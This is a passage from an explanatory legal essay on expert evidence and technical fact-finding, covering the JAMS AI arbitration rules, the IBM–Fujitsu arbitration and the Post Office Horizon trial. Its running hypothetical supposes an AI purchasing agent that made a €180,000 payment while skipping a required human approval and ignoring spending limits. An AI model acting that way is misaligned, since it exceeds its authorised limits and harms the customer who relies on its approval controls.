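Other courts require less. In the First Circuit, which covers Puerto Rico and part of New England, K&L Gates' *Behind the Curtain* (2016) reports that the adviser should file a closing statement confirming that they followed the job description, but not an expert report. The parties may then never learn what the adviser said.

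If the adviser is wrong, the remedy is an appeal against the judge's decision. The Federal Circuit reviews from scratch a ruling made without a trial, and it suggested taking a "hard look" when the judge had used an adviser. Judge Dyk, one of the three judges on the appeal, still worried that the adviser might have influenced the trial judge too much, and he warned that a trial judge's view carries weight on appeal in practice. He agreed with the result because Intel could win on grounds that did not raise this problem.

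The exception for general knowledge would cause more trouble with AI. Engineers broadly agree on what a decoder in a microprocessor does, but an adviser in an AI case might sincerely treat a disputed view as general knowledge, such as the view that a model's written reasoning shows why it acted. The customer in the purchasing dispute could then lose because of that view without having had a chance to challenge it.

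### Engineers as judges

The Unified Patent Court, which most European Union countries share, has technically qualified judges. They must have a degree and proven expertise in a field of technology, and know the relevant law. The court's central division normally hears a case with two legal judges and one technical judge. Its local divisions start with three legal judges and add a technical one if a party asks, or if the defendant counterclaims that the patent is invalid.

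The member states appoint these judges, and the president of the first-instance court assigns one with suitable expertise to each case. The parties can object to a conflict of interest but cannot choose someone else. Conflicts are a concern because many technical judges work part-time and also practise as patent attorneys.

The parties cannot cross-examine a technical judge. The court's founding agreement partly makes up for this by allowing decisions on the merits to rest only on grounds, facts and evidence that the parties have had a chance to comment on. A technical judge who knows something that neither side has mentioned should therefore raise it openly. This rule is difficult to enforce in the judges' private discussions, where the two legally trained judges may trust the technical judge's view. A party that thinks the panel got the technology wrong can appeal on facts and law to a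 panel that includes two other technical judges.

Germany's Federal Patent Court goes further by having three technical judges and two legal ones decide requests to cancel a patent. The technical judges are full members of the court with scientific or engineering degrees and professional experience, and many used to be patent examiners. The court tells the parties early which points it expects to matter, which gives them time to correct a misunderstanding. Appeals go to the Federal Court of Justice, whose judges are lawyers. They can appoint an outside technical expert, and they usually have an expert's help when they overrule the technical judges.

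Neither court could hear the purchasing dispute, because both deal only with patents and closely related matters. But parties in arbitration can get similar expertise by making a computer scientist one of three arbitrators. That arbitrator would probably spot a meaningless test faster than two lawyers would. The parties would have to watch for the arbitrator's existing views about how models work, which may not emerge until the award arrives, when it is usually too late to appeal.

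### China's technical investigators

Chinese courts that hear technical intellectual property cases can assign a technical investigator, who is a member of the court's support staff. Some investigators are permanent employees, and others come temporarily from patent offices, universities or companies. Rules that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2019 require the court to tell the parties who the investigator is, and the parties can ask for a replacement if there is a conflict of interest.

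The investigator does much more than an American technical adviser. He or she can suggest which technical facts to investigate, help inspect and preserve evidence, and, with the judge's permission, question the parties at the hearing. The investigator then attends the judges' deliberations but has no vote. In the purchasing dispute, an investigator could go to the integrator's office and copy the payment tool's settings before anyone changed them.

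But the parties do not see the investigator's written opinion. It goes into the court's file for the judges, and the parties can only guess at its contents from the investigator's questions. The judges remain responsible for the findings of fact, so an error becomes grounds for appealing their judgment. An investigator who deliberately gives a false opinion can face legal penalties, but an honest mistake may be hard for anyone outside the court to find.

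### Whether people defer to a neutral expert

Each of these systems depends on the decision-maker treating neutral advice as useful but fallible. Most experiments on this have used mock jurors, and their results conflict. In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed 686 registered voters a video of a rape trial. The mock jurors gave a court's expert no more weight than a party's expert. But those who deliberated responded less to what the court's expert said, so they may have examined neutral testimony less closely.

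*Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert* (Cooper and Hall, 2000) found much more deference. Mock jurors heard a car accident claim with medical experts on each side and, in some versions, a third appointed by the court. They sided with the court's expert in every version except the one where that expert favoured a company. That result is worrying for an AI developer that hopes a neutral expert will clear it.

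*The effects of independent expert recommendations on juror judgments of auditor negligence* (Grenier, Lowe and colleagues, 2015) tested directly whether jurors rubber-stamp an independent expert's conclusion. The study varied whether the auditors in a mock case had taken the sensible precaution of using a specialist. This affected the jurors' judgments when the expert had cleared the auditors, but not when the expert had found them negligent. The equivalent in the purchasing dispute would be a jury that ignores how carefully the integrator tested its instructions once a neutral expert has blamed it.

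Partisan experts do not guarantee careful decisions either. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) found that hearing competing experts was not enough to help less sophisticated people decide as well as sophisticated ones. These experiments are also weak evidence about judges and arbitrators, who have more practice at doubting experts and have to give reasons for their decisions.

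### Experts who do not know who hired them

A party can also hire its own expert without telling the expert which side is paying. The Civil Jury Project's *Blinded Experts*, an enthusiastic guide for lawyers, explains the method. A lawyer gives an intermediary the case file and the qualifications needed. The intermediary finds an expert who is willing to testify for either side, passes on the file, and returns a written opinion. The lawyer then decides whether to disclose the opinion. If the lawyer discloses it, the expert learns who the client is, and the intermediary certifies that it consulted only one blinded expert.

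Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, tested how persuasive blinded experts are. They showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial with one medical expert for each side. In some versions, one of the experts was blinded. Jurors found the blinded expert significantly more credible. Blinding doubled the odds of a verdict for the side that used it and moved damages in its favour by more than $100,000.

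Without a blinded expert, 46 per cent of jurors found the doctor negligent. Doubling those odds would raise the share to about 63 per cent, and halving them would lower it to about 30 per cent. But the researchers had written negligent care into the case, so a blinded expert for the defence moved jurors away from the intended answer. The experiment shows that blinding makes experts more convincing, but not that it makes verdicts more accurate.

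A follow-up, *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016), found that jurors who deliberated together also saw blinded experts as more credible, although other facts and the jurors' values still mattered a good deal. In a mock criminal trial, a blinded expert helped the defence but not the prosecution.

Blinding removes one source of bias, but the lawyer still chooses what evidence the expert sees. If the customer's lawyer includes only the 20 worst transcripts, even an expert who doesn't know who is paying will see a biased sample. The lawyer can also drop an unfavourable opinion and hire an unblinded expert instead, and the other side will generally never find out. If specialists are evenly split on whether the model or the instructions caused the payment, half of all blinded experts would favour the customer, and tribunals would mostly hear from that half.

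### Source-code protective orders

Experts of every kind need something to examine, and in software patent cases this is often the other side's source code, the instructions that its programmers wrote. Companies are reluctant to show it to a competitor. US courts deal with this through a protective order, which limits who may see confidential material and how they may use it. The federal court in Northern California publishes a model order that many parties adapt. It works roughly like this:

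1. The owner puts the code on a computer with no internet or network connection, in a secure room, usually at its lawyers' office. The reviewers must be able to search it.
2. The other side names the experts it wants to send and discloses their employers and past work as witnesses. The owner can object before they see anything, and the judge settles any disagreement.
3. The reviewers read the code on that computer. They may not copy it to another device, and the owner may watch them to make sure they don't.
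4. They may ask for paper copies of the limited parts they need for court filings or expert reports. They can't print the whole program and read it at home.
5. The receiving side records who has inspected the code and keeps the printouts locked up.
6. Under an optional clause, anyone who has seen certain secret technical material may not help to write or amend patent claims in the same field until two years after the case ends. This stops a lawyer from using what they learned to draft a patent aimed at the owner's next product.

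Parties often negotiate stricter versions, with a maximum number of printed pages or a ban on developing competing products.

This works because a programmer can learn a lot from reading code. It would also help with the payment tool in the purchasing dispute, where an expert could find the line that lets a payment run without approval. But an expert can learn little from reading the model's weights. The expert has to run the agent, perhaps thousands of times, and a large model needs specialised servers, not a single offline computer.

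The standard order does not cover several issues that arise when an expert runs the model. The expert would need the right version and settings, safe copies of the tools the agent used, and permission to take the results away. The tests would probably run on the developer's own servers, so its staff could read the expert's questions and work out the customer's theory before the hearing. An order for AI testing should probably keep those questions from the developer's lawyers until both sides exchange reports.

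The ban on related work would also be harder on AI experts. Many software experts can easily go two years without drafting patents, but a researcher who studies language models for a living could not accept a ban on developing competing models. The strictest orders might therefore leave the customer with no expert.

### Testing and secrecy under the WIPO rules

The World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, runs an arbitration service whose rules deal with testing more directly. Arbitrators can order a party to make property available for inspection or testing by the other side, the arbitrators or their expert. If the parties agree, the arbitrators can also have them write a joint technical primer. In the purchasing dispute, a primer could explain what a system prompt is and how random choices affect replays, so the parties don't have to argue about these points at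 the hearing.

A party that wants to rely on an experiment must tell the other side its purpose, method, results and conclusion. The other side can ask to see it repeated, and the arbitrators decide whether the request is justified. If the developer says the agent skipped approval in only two of 1,000 replays, the customer's expert could ask to watch another 1,000. But the duty covers only experiments that a party intends to use, so a developer could try ten set-ups and report only the most favourable one. The customer would then have to ask the arbitrators to order the developer to produce the results of the other nine.

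Under the rules, a party normally explains why its information is confidential without revealing it, and the arbitrators decide who may see it and on what conditions. In exceptional cases, the arbitrators can appoint a confidentiality adviser to make that decision instead. They can also ask the adviser to act as an expert and report on specific questions without showing the secret material to the other party or even to the arbitrators.

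Suppose the developer refuses to hand over its safety tests because they would help competitors. The arbitrators could ask the adviser whether the tests had shown, before the sale, that the model ignored approval rules. The adviser might answer that it did so in 3 per cent of relevant tests and that the developer knew. The customer could comment on the report, question the adviser at a hearing and bring its own expert. But neither that expert nor the arbitrators could check whether the adviser had missed a file or misunderstood how the tests worked. A losing party might also try to have the award set aside, arguing that it had had no fair chance to answer the evidence.

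Asking the adviser seems acceptable for a narrow question with a checkable answer, such as whether a test took place. It is much riskier to ask why the model made the payment, because the answer depends on the adviser's judgement as well as on the secret files.

### When the only expert belongs to one school

Neutral experts sometimes disagree. The Jury Expert's *Forensic Mental Health Evaluations* (2013) examines how often independent experts for the court reach the same view of the same case. In Hawaii, courts send felony defendants whose fitness for trial is in doubt to three independent evaluators. The psychologists Gowensmith, Murrie and Boccaccini reported in 2012 that all three evaluators agreed in 71 per cent of first evaluations. In the other 29 per cent, a court that appointed only one neutral expert would not have known that another could have given a different answer.

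The law professor Keith Findley similarly warns in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Is an adversarial justice system compatible with good science?* that a court's expert may not be neutral or right. AI researchers could easily disagree as widely as Hawaii's evaluators, so a single neutral expert from one school of thought would probably sound more certain than the field is.

Judges can reduce this risk and still use neutral experts. Rule 706 allows more than one expert, so a court could appoint two people known to disagree, although this would cost more. Cecil and Willging also describe a proposal by the law professor E. Donald Elliott for cases where a party's expert uses a doubtful method. The court's expert would review the methods of the parties' experts, as a peer reviewer does for a scientific journal, and would give no opinion on who should win. In the purchasing dispute, that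 reviewer could say whether 50 replays are enough to support a conclusion, leaving the parties' experts to argue about the cause.

A neutral expert can also help a court get evidence that a party has refused to provide. One judge told Cecil and Willging about a planned school for children with disabilities, on a site that might have been on an earthquake fault. Eminent experts on both sides contradicted each other, and the defendants had refused the testing that could have settled the matter. The judge could have ruled against the plaintiffs for lack of proof, but he reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The court ordered the tests, which ruled out the danger, and the judge allowed the school to be built. In the purchasing dispute, a court's expert could likewise specify which replays the developer should run, and both sides' experts could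 examine the results.

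## The IBM–Fujitsu arbitration and the JAMS rules for AI disputes

When a tribunal orders tests on a secret system, someone has to provide a room, decide who may enter it and check what leaves it. In the 1980s, two arbitrators worked out how to do this for a software dispute between IBM and its Japanese competitor Fujitsu. In 2024 JAMS, an American company that runs private arbitrations, issued rules for AI disputes that also have experts work in a secured room but leave many of the details open.

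### A dispute over hundreds of programs

IBM's System/360 was a family of large computers from the 1960s that shared an operating system, the software that manages a computer's hardware and runs other programs. A customer could write payroll and accounting programs for a small IBM machine and later move them to a bigger one. Customers invested so much in these programs that a competitor could win them over by selling a machine that ran them. Fujitsu began developing such a computer in 1971 and shipped its first operating system for it in 1976.

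In October 1982 IBM accused Fujitsu of copying its operating system. Fujitsu replied that it had designed its own system and that the only IBM technology it had used was in the public domain. Both companies were worried because the law was unsettled. *The Use of Arbitration in Copyright Disputes* (Stork, 1989) explains that IBM had not registered copyright in its operating systems until 1978, that no American court had yet held that such software could be copyrighted, and that Japanese law offered IBM less protection.

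The companies settled in July 1983. Fujitsu admitted nothing but paid a lump sum for past use and agreed to pay fees on future sales. The settlement did not make clear which IBM material Fujitsu could use or whether American or Japanese law applied. Executives from both companies would have 60 days to resolve any disagreement before it went to binding arbitration. IBM demanded arbitration in July 1985.

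### Why the arbitrators stopped comparing programs

IBM chose John Jones, a retired railway executive who knew computer systems, as one arbitrator. Fujitsu chose Robert Mnookin, a law professor at Stanford, as the other. The first sessions looked like a trial, with six to ten lawyers on each side and 25 to 40 company officers in the room. They made little progress, and later sessions involved fewer people. A computer science professor gave the arbitrators a four-day presentation on the technology, and each company ran seminars for them.

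The arbitrators subpoenaed many documents but decided not to analyse each of the hundreds of programs in dispute. Stork, who interviewed Mnookin, reports that comparing them line by line would have been overwhelming. In February 1987, with some issues settled, the companies signed the Washington Agreement, which allowed the arbitrators to impose a licence if they needed one to resolve the rest.

They used that power in September 1987, 26 months into the arbitration. Their order let Fujitsu examine IBM's operating-system software under supervision and guaranteed IBM payment for past and future use. It gave the companies rules for the next decade but did not settle who had copied what. Tech Monitor, a computing trade publication, reported that the arbitrators had made no finding of improper conduct by Fujitsu.

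*The IBM–Fujitsu Arbitration* (Bühring-Uhle, 1991) describes the process as an interplay between the parties' negotiations and the arbitrators' decisions. The process depended on the parties' consent, because without the extra authority that consent gives, a tribunal has to decide the claim in front of it. The customer in the purchasing dispute mainly wants its €180,000 back and would gain little from rules about future payments. The integrator and the developer might want such rules if they sell other agents together. They could agree on what to log and how to share losses without learning why this agent paid.

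### The secured facility

Fujitsu had to set up the facility in Japan, and the arbitrators appointed Eisuke Ikuta as its independent administrator. In Tech Monitor's account, Fujitsu requested the source code and licensed manuals for an IBM program, and IBM had to deliver them to the facility. Only specified Fujitsu employees who did not otherwise develop software could examine them there. These employees filled in forms called survey sheets with the facts they were allowed to take, and the sheets had to pass a check before leaving the building.

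Fujitsu's programmers then wrote their own software from the approved sheets, without seeing IBM's code. IBM could not bring a claim over anything on an approved sheet. If the checkers approved something by mistake, IBM bore the loss, so it had to trust them.

The arbitrators allowed the sheets to describe what IBM's programs did, but not how they did it. For example, an employee could record the required format of a program's request to IBM's system to open a file, because Fujitsu's system had to accept the same request, but not how IBM had organised the code that opened the file.

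The arbitrators left the price open in 1987 and held secret hearings on the detailed ground rules for more than a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fujitsu to Pay Big Premium for IBM Data*. In November 1988 they ordered Fujitsu to pay $237 million at once. Tech Monitor calculated that this brought Fujitsu's payments to IBM to $833 million, including $65 million for use before 1983. Access to the facility and immunity from claims cost between $25.7 million and $51.3 million for the first year, depending on how much Fujitsu used the facility. Neither company published the cost of the arbitration, but both reportedly spent millions on lawyers.

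The facility was due to close in January 1996, with other arrangements for some later programs. The arbitrators kept authority over any further disputes until November 2002, but according to Fujitsu's chronology, the companies agreed to end the arbitration in May 1997.

### Why both companies accepted it

Observers at the time disagreed about who had won. Tech Monitor called Fujitsu the runaway winner, while Time's *Intellectual Property* reported that some analysts saw a victory for IBM. The Los Angeles Times' *Commercial Cases Increase 84% Since ’83* reported that others thought IBM had been foolish to give a law professor and a retired railway executive so much control over its future.

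The arbitrators ended a long dispute between two companies that still had to compete. It is harder to judge how well the checks on the survey sheets worked, because most accounts were written before the facility opened or soon after.

It helped that, as Stork points out, both companies were large enough to survive an unfavourable decision and so could accept a compromise. A small company with one product may also want a compromise, but a larger opponent with a strong case has less reason to offer one. It also helped that the arbitrators could penalise violations and settle new disagreements, so they did not have to foresee every problem in 1987. Stork expected few other companies to follow the example because so many unusual circumstances had come together.

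Mnookin gives more credit to the design of the process. In Harvard Law School's *Bargain Hunting*, he says such cases taught him that a lawyer can be a "process architect" who builds procedures for companies to work out their differences over time. He was describing his own work, but the design does seem to have mattered. Fujitsu wanted to know what IBM's programs did, and IBM mainly wanted to hide how they did it, so a neutral person could separate the two kinds of information.

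That separation would only partly work for an AI failure. If the question is how often the purchasing agent skips approval, an expert can report what the agent does without revealing the developer's methods. But if the customer claims that the developer carelessly trained the model to prioritize finishing tasks over following instructions, the expert would have to describe the training, which is the kind of information the arbitrators kept inside the building in Japan.

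### What JAMS offers

Wolters Kluwer's *JAMS Publishes Artificial Intelligence Arbitration Rules, but Are They Fit for Purpose?* describes JAMS as the first arbitral institution to publish rules tailored to AI. The first version took effect in April 2024, and JAMS (2024) replaced it with a revised text on 14 June. The rules apply when the parties choose them. They can also apply to an AI dispute when the contract sends disputes to JAMS without naming a set of rules.

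JAMS presents the rules as clear procedures for problems specific to AI, such as liability and algorithmic transparency. Their main attractions are speed, confidentiality and qualified arbitrators. The hearing should normally start within 135 days of the preliminary conference, where the arbitrator plans the case. A protective order applies automatically unless the parties agree on another, and the parties and their lawyers must keep the details of the arbitration confidential. A developer may disclose more under these protections, but they also make it hard for other companies to learn how arbitrators have applied the rules.

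If the parties can't agree on an arbitrator, JAMS sends them at least five names. Each side can strike out two and rank the rest. Subject to availability, JAMS proposes only people it has approved for technical disputes. They should need less teaching than most judges, though someone who knows software patents may know little about language models.

The rules could also help prevent separate cases from reaching different answers about the same payment. JAMS can combine arbitrations that share issues of fact or law, even if the parties are not identical. If the customer's contract with the integrator and the integrator's contract with the developer both send disputes to JAMS, one arbitrator could hear both. The parties would usually give up their right to choose an arbitrator for the second case. JAMS cannot combine the cases if the developer's contract sends disputes to a court instead.

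### Who controls the room

Rule 16.1(b) covers the inspection of AI systems and "related materials", including hardware, software, models and training data. The secured room under this rule differs a good deal from the one in Japan.

| | IBM–Fujitsu | JAMS |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets up the room? | Fujitsu, which wanted to inspect | The party whose system the experts will inspect |
| Who supervises it? | An administrator whom the arbitrators appointed | The rule requires no neutral supervisor |
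| Who goes in? | Specified Fujitsu employees who did not otherwise develop software | One or more experts |
| What may they take out? | Survey sheets that had passed a check | No "produced materials or information" |

Under the JAMS rule, the developer in the purchasing dispute would set up the computers, load the model and manage the room. That is a reasonable way to protect weights worth billions of dollars, but the developer also has an interest in what the expert finds. An arbitrator could reduce this conflict of interest by appointing an administrator, as Mnookin and his colleague did. JD Supra's *Arbitration in the German Defense Sector* describes another option, in which the tribunal has an outsider hold documents in escrow and permits forensic examination only under an expert's supervision. A neutral data centre could perhaps hold a copy of the model in the same way, although many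 developers would object to the weights leaving their servers.

The ban on removing information is also stricter than it needs to be. Read literally, it would stop an expert from leaving with a note that the agent skipped approval in 12 of 1,000 replays. The drafters cannot have meant that, because the same rule provides for some experts to write reports. But the rule has no procedure for deciding what a report may include, and a developer could use that gap to object to every number. Survey sheets would help, because an administrator could approve a sheet with the test instructions, the number of runs and the results, and refuse one that copied out training data.

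Lawyers may not enter the room. Wolters Kluwer warns that the opposing party and its lawyers would not see the protected material and would have to rely on the expert. A lawyer who has never seen the material will find it hard to question the developer's engineer about it. In a US patent case, by contrast, a court order usually lets outside lawyers read the limited printouts of source code that an expert selects.

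The vague term "related materials" makes this worse. Wolters Kluwer asks whether it covers a developer's internal messages about its own system. Suppose one of the developer's engineers wrote before the sale, "It still ignores spending limits about once in fifty tries." That message might be the best evidence in the case, and any lawyer could understand it. But if it counts as related material, the customer's lawyers could not read it, and an expert would have to find it in the developer's room.

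The rules also define AI broadly, as "a machine-based system capable of completing tasks that would otherwise require cognition". Wolters Kluwer notes that this might cover an ordinary computer that stores information. The integrator could then try to have the same restrictions applied to its simple payment tool as to the model, even though the tool's settings might fit on one page.

### Who chooses the experts

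The April 2024 version required the parties to agree on any expert who would inspect an AI system or give an opinion on it. If they could not agree, the arbitrator chose the expert. Testimony on technical issues was limited to evidence at the hearing and a report on the arbitrator's questions. Wolters Kluwer objected that parties would no longer be able to put forward their own technical experts and work with them on the case.

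The June version largely answers that objection. The arbitrator now designates experts under Rule 16.1(b) only if the parties jointly ask, and looks first at a list that JAMS keeps. The limits on testimony apply only to these experts. The rule does not expressly let each side choose who enters the room, but other rules require the parties to list their expert witnesses and exchange reports, so each side can clearly still appoint its own experts.

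Under this change, a developer that expects a neutral expert to find against it can refuse to join the request. The arbitrator might appoint one anyway under the general power to alter the procedures, but the developer would argue that the rule requires the parties' agreement. Under the IBA rules, by contrast, arbitrators need only consult the parties before appointing an expert.

If the parties agree on a neutral expert, they share the cost equally unless the arbitrator shifts it. In a dispute over €180,000, an expert who charges €60,000 would cost the customer €30,000, a sixth of what it lost, before it knew whether it would recover anything. The expert also answers only the arbitrator's questions. An arbitrator who asks whether the model "worked correctly" may get a confident answer to a question that mixes contractual and technical issues. It would be better to ask how often the agent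 pays without approval under the original instructions, and how often it does so after someone rewrites them. The parties should have a chance to suggest questions like these.

### Finding the model that failed

The expert must first establish that the model provided for inspection is the one that made the payment. Developers often update a model or the software around it without changing the product's name. Rule 16.1(b) makes the developer responsible for providing the system but includes no check on which version it provides.

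An expert could compare hashes, short codes that a program calculates from a file and that change if anyone alters the file. This only works if the developer recorded the hash when it deployed the version. Otherwise the expert would have to rely on release records, or replay payments that the agent handled normally that week and see whether it behaves similarly. A close match would be some evidence that the versions are the same, but two versions can behave alike on routine payments and differ on the unusual one that caused the dispute.

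The developer may also be about to delete the version. The JAMS emergency procedure could help, since JAMS usually appoints an emergency arbitrator within 24 hours of a request, and the arbitrator sets a timetable within about two business days. The customer must show that it will otherwise suffer immediate loss or damage. Losing the only copy of the model seems to qualify, but the customer would need some evidence that the developer was about to delete it. The customer would also need an arbitration agreement that covers the developer, which it may not have if its contract is only with the integrator.

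It's less clear whether the expert may run experiments, because the rule refers to "inspection" and to making systems "available". A Fujitsu employee could get what Fujitsu needed by reading code and manuals, but an expert examining a language model has to run it. An arbitrator would probably read "available" to include running the model, but the customer should still ask for an order that explicitly allows this and sets the number of runs. The WIPO rules avoid this argument by expressly mentioning testing.

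### Times, old versions and backups

Metadata is information about a file, such as who created or changed it and when. Under the JAMS rules, parties normally do not have to produce metadata other than email header fields unless the other side shows a "compelling need". The same test applies to documents on backup servers and tapes.

For a dispute about a late delivery, those limits may save money with little loss. In the purchasing dispute, the file's edit history may be the only evidence of whether someone changed the system prompt before or after the payment, and the old prompt may survive only in a backup. The exception for emails would still let the tribunal check the header to see whether the manager's approval arrived before the payment.

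The time of each payment is part of a log's content rather than metadata, so the integrator should have to produce it with the rest of the log. The model may not count as an "electronic document", because a separate rule covers the inspection of AI systems. The customer can therefore argue that the backup limit does not apply to an old model on a backup server. If the arbitrator treats the old model as an ordinary document, the customer has to show compelling need.

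These limits seem to have been carried over from JAMS's general rules rather than chosen with AI evidence in mind. Wolters Kluwer found that, apart from the inspection rule and the protective order, the AI procedures are almost the same as the expedited procedures in the general rules. Parties under the general rules can choose those procedures to save time, but the AI rules apply them automatically.

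A customer could probably show compelling need for a prompt's edit history if its expert explains which disputed question the history would settle. The request would be easier to raise at the preliminary conference, where the arbitrator can vary the limits on electronic documents after discussing them with the parties. If the burden of production seems out of proportion to the dispute, the arbitrator may also make the customer pay the reasonable cost in advance, and decide in the award who finally bears it.

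### Whether 105 days is long enough

Before the first preliminary conference, the parties must exchange all relevant documents except those protected by legal privilege, such as confidential advice from their lawyers, or explain in writing why they have not fully done so. After the conference, they have up to 75 days to finish obtaining factual evidence and up to 105 days for expert evidence. The hearing must start within 60 days of the 75-day deadline, which gives the 135-day limit. Unless the arbitrator orders otherwise, the parties can file their expert reports as late as 14 days before the hearing, so an expert might have only two weeks to answer the other side's tests.

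In the purchasing dispute, 75 days should be plenty to establish the simple facts about the approval field and the payment tool, but testing the cause could take much longer. Suppose the parties argue for 30 days about what the expert may take out of the room, and the developer then needs 40 days to restore the old version and build safe copies of the payment tools. That leaves the expert 35 of the 105 days allowed for expert discovery. The replays would fit in that time, since 3,000 ten-minute replays would take 500 hours on one copy of the agent, or about two days on ten copies. But if the first results suggest that the customer's settings mattered, the expert has to design new tests, and the developer may have to set up the room again.

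Short deadlines usually favour the party that already has the evidence. The developer's engineers could have been testing the model since the day of the payment, while the customer's expert has to wait for the room to open. The arbitrator can extend the deadlines for good cause, and the customer would have an obvious reason to ask if the developer delivered the model late. The IBM–Fujitsu arbitration took 26 months to reach its first order and another 14 to settle the price and details, though that dispute was much larger.

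The rules also limit access to staff. Each side can normally take one deposition, in which a lawyer questions a witness under oath before the hearing. The customer might have to choose between the engineer who tested whether the model followed instructions and the manager who approved its release. The arbitrator can allow more depositions after considering the complexity of the facts and the amount at stake, and a party must bring to the hearing any employee the other side requests. But a lawyer who first questions an engineer at the hearing has little time to follow up on a surprising answer.

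The arbitrator can alter any of these procedures for good cause, and Wolters Kluwer accepts that this may reduce the risks. This power is most useful to a customer whose lawyers and expert know what to ask for at the start. The parties can also agree on different procedures, ideally in the purchase contract, when neither yet knows who will need the evidence. Negotiating them would be much harder after €180,000 had gone missing. The contract could require the developer to keep each version of the model for two years after its last use, record its hash and let an outside expert run it in a room that a neutral administrator supervises. The developer would need some extra storage for this.

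## The Post Office Horizon trial and the software's error records

A contractual right to technical records helps only if someone uses it. Britain's state-owned Post Office had such a right for Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu ran for Post Office branches. Yet in 2017 the Post Office's lawyers told the High Court in London that Fujitsu's log of known errors was irrelevant and outside the Post Office's control. They were wrong on both points, and the log became some of the most important evidence in the case.

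A trial in *Bates v Post Office*, held between March and July 2019, was about whether Horizon could have caused losses that the Post Office blamed on the people running its branches. Mr Justice Fraser gave his decision in *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019).

### How a shortfall became a debt

Subpostmasters run local post offices under contract. The Post Office introduced Horizon across its branches in 2000, switched to an online version in 2010 and upgraded that in 2017. Every four or five weeks, Horizon used its record of transactions to calculate how much cash and stock a branch should hold, and the subpostmaster entered how much was actually there. If that was less than Horizon's figure, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference. A subpostmaster who owed more than £150 could ask for time to pay, but Horizon had no way to record that they disputed the debt.

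Fewer than 600 subpostmasters sued the Post Office over shortfalls totalling about £18.7 million, which they said bugs in Horizon had caused. The Post Office blamed carelessness or crime, and counterclaimed for fraud.

The court dealt with the contracts first and then with 15 technical questions that the parties' lawyers had agreed. The main ones were whether bugs could cause shortfalls, whether Horizon was "robust" and extremely unlikely to be the cause of shortfalls, and whether Fujitsu could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. Later trials were supposed to decide what had caused each claimant's losses, but the parties settled in December 2019. The judgment therefore doesn't establish how much of the £18.7 million was due to bugs.

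A tribunal could divide the purchasing dispute in the same way, asking first whether the agent was capable of paying without approval and then why it made this payment. The wording of the first question would matter a lot. The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, thought a bug that had never caused a loss did not really have the potential to cause one. Fraser held that Worden had answered a different question from the one the parties had agreed.

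### Starting from the faults or from the design

Each side had one computing expert. Jason Coyne, for the subpostmasters, started with the fault records written by Fujitsu's own staff. The Known Error Log described problems and how support staff should handle them. Separate support tickets, which Fujitsu called PEAKs, recorded the investigation of each report. A log entry could make a bug look like a single incident when the tickets showed it had come back. In one ticket from 2006, a Fujitsu employee wrote that a problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks".

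Coyne and his team looked at about 7,500 of these records, nearly ten times as many as Worden. Worden took what he called a "top down" approach, studying Horizon's design and identifying 18 "countermeasures" that should prevent errors or limit their effects. Some were software features, such as a database that could recover after a power cut. Others were people, including subpostmasters who might notice that their accounts were wrong. Fraser agreed with the claimants' lawyer that, by this reasoning, the lawsuit itself would be a countermeasure.

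Worden also set aside shortfalls that the Post Office had later corrected. His count of lasting effects would leave out a subpostmaster who was £1,000 short because of a bug and waited months for a correction. This makes the software look more reliable than it was, though it would be a reasonable way to estimate what the Post Office finally owed its subpostmasters.

### The argument that bugs were too rare

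Worden's most striking evidence was a calculation, which went roughly like this:

1. The Post Office had an average of 13,560 branches over 19 years. Multiplying by 12 months a year gives about 3 million monthly branch accounts.
2. The claimants' branches handled only 0.37 times as many transactions as the average branch, so a bug was less likely to hit them. Dividing 3 million by 0.37 gives about 8 million.
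3. Suppose a bug struck 16 times and cost £1,000 each time. The chance that it hit a particular claimant's branch in a particular month was 16 in 8 million, or 2 in a million.
4. For a one-in-ten chance that some bug of this kind hit that branch in that month, Horizon would need 50,000 of them, because 50,000 × 16 ÷ 8,000,000 = 0.1.
5. No commercial system could have gone live with 50,000 serious bugs, so bugs could not explain much of the claimants' losses.

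Worden's multiplication is right, although he had to correct a tenfold error in his report before he testified. But he calculated the chance of a bug hitting a branch and month picked at random, while the claimants were complaining about months in which money had already gone missing. Suppose 600 of the 3 million accounts had large unexplained shortfalls, half from bugs and half from theft or mistakes. Bugs would have hit only one account in 10,000, but the chance that a bug caused any given large shortfall would be one in two.

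Post Office Scandal's *This guy should never be let near a witness-box again* compares the argument to telling a murder jury that the defendant is probably innocent because murder is rare. A person chosen at random probably would be innocent, but the police did not choose the defendant at random.

Fraser made the same objection. The claimants had joined the case because they had unexplained shortfalls, so Worden could not treat them as a random sample. The bugs did not affect branches at random either. One could affect only branches that sold foreign currency. Another, named after the town of Dalmellington, seems to have affected only outreach branches, which are small services that a subpostmaster runs at a separate site from the main branch. It put one branch's accounts out by about £25,000 and remained undiscovered for five years. Under Worden's method, it would have seemed overwhelmingly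 unlikely that this bug had affected anyone's accounts during those years, but it had.

Worden's reasoning was also circular. He treated Fujitsu's count of each bug's occurrences as complete, and he relied on Horizon's "good in-service record" when the trial was about whether it had one. He expected money lost through small bugs to turn up somewhere else, but he had missed a passage in a report he had read saying that the Post Office had added large unexplained balances to its own profits.

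The software researcher Derek Jones says a proper estimate would need the number of coding mistakes in the system and the chance that ordinary use triggers each one. He knows of nobody outside research projects who has obtained those figures.

The Post Office had a point that the bugs the experts found may not explain all of the claimants' losses. Worden put the total effect of the Dalmellington bug at about £100,000, less than 1 per cent of the claims, and the Post Office had corrected nearly all of it. But the claims were small compared with the whole network. If each shortfall was £1,000, the £18.7 million claimed would represent 18,700 shortfalls, or about 0.6 per cent of the 3 million accounts. Horizon could have produced correct accounts more than 99 per cent of the time and still have caused every one of those shortfalls.

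The *Noting Paper* that the Post Office's solicitors, Womble Bond Dickinson, wrote about Worden's report shows that they wanted him to explain in words why Horizon was sound. They warned that some judges dislike numbers and that Fraser might ignore them. Worden replied that engineers assess risk with statistics. His mistake seems to have come from his professional habits rather than from pressure by the lawyers, so a statement of independence would not have caught it.

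Fraser said he would have refused permission for a statistician because detailed evidence about real faults was much more useful. That was probably right for this trial, but a statistician might have spotted the problem with Worden's sample before the parties spent days of the hearing on it.

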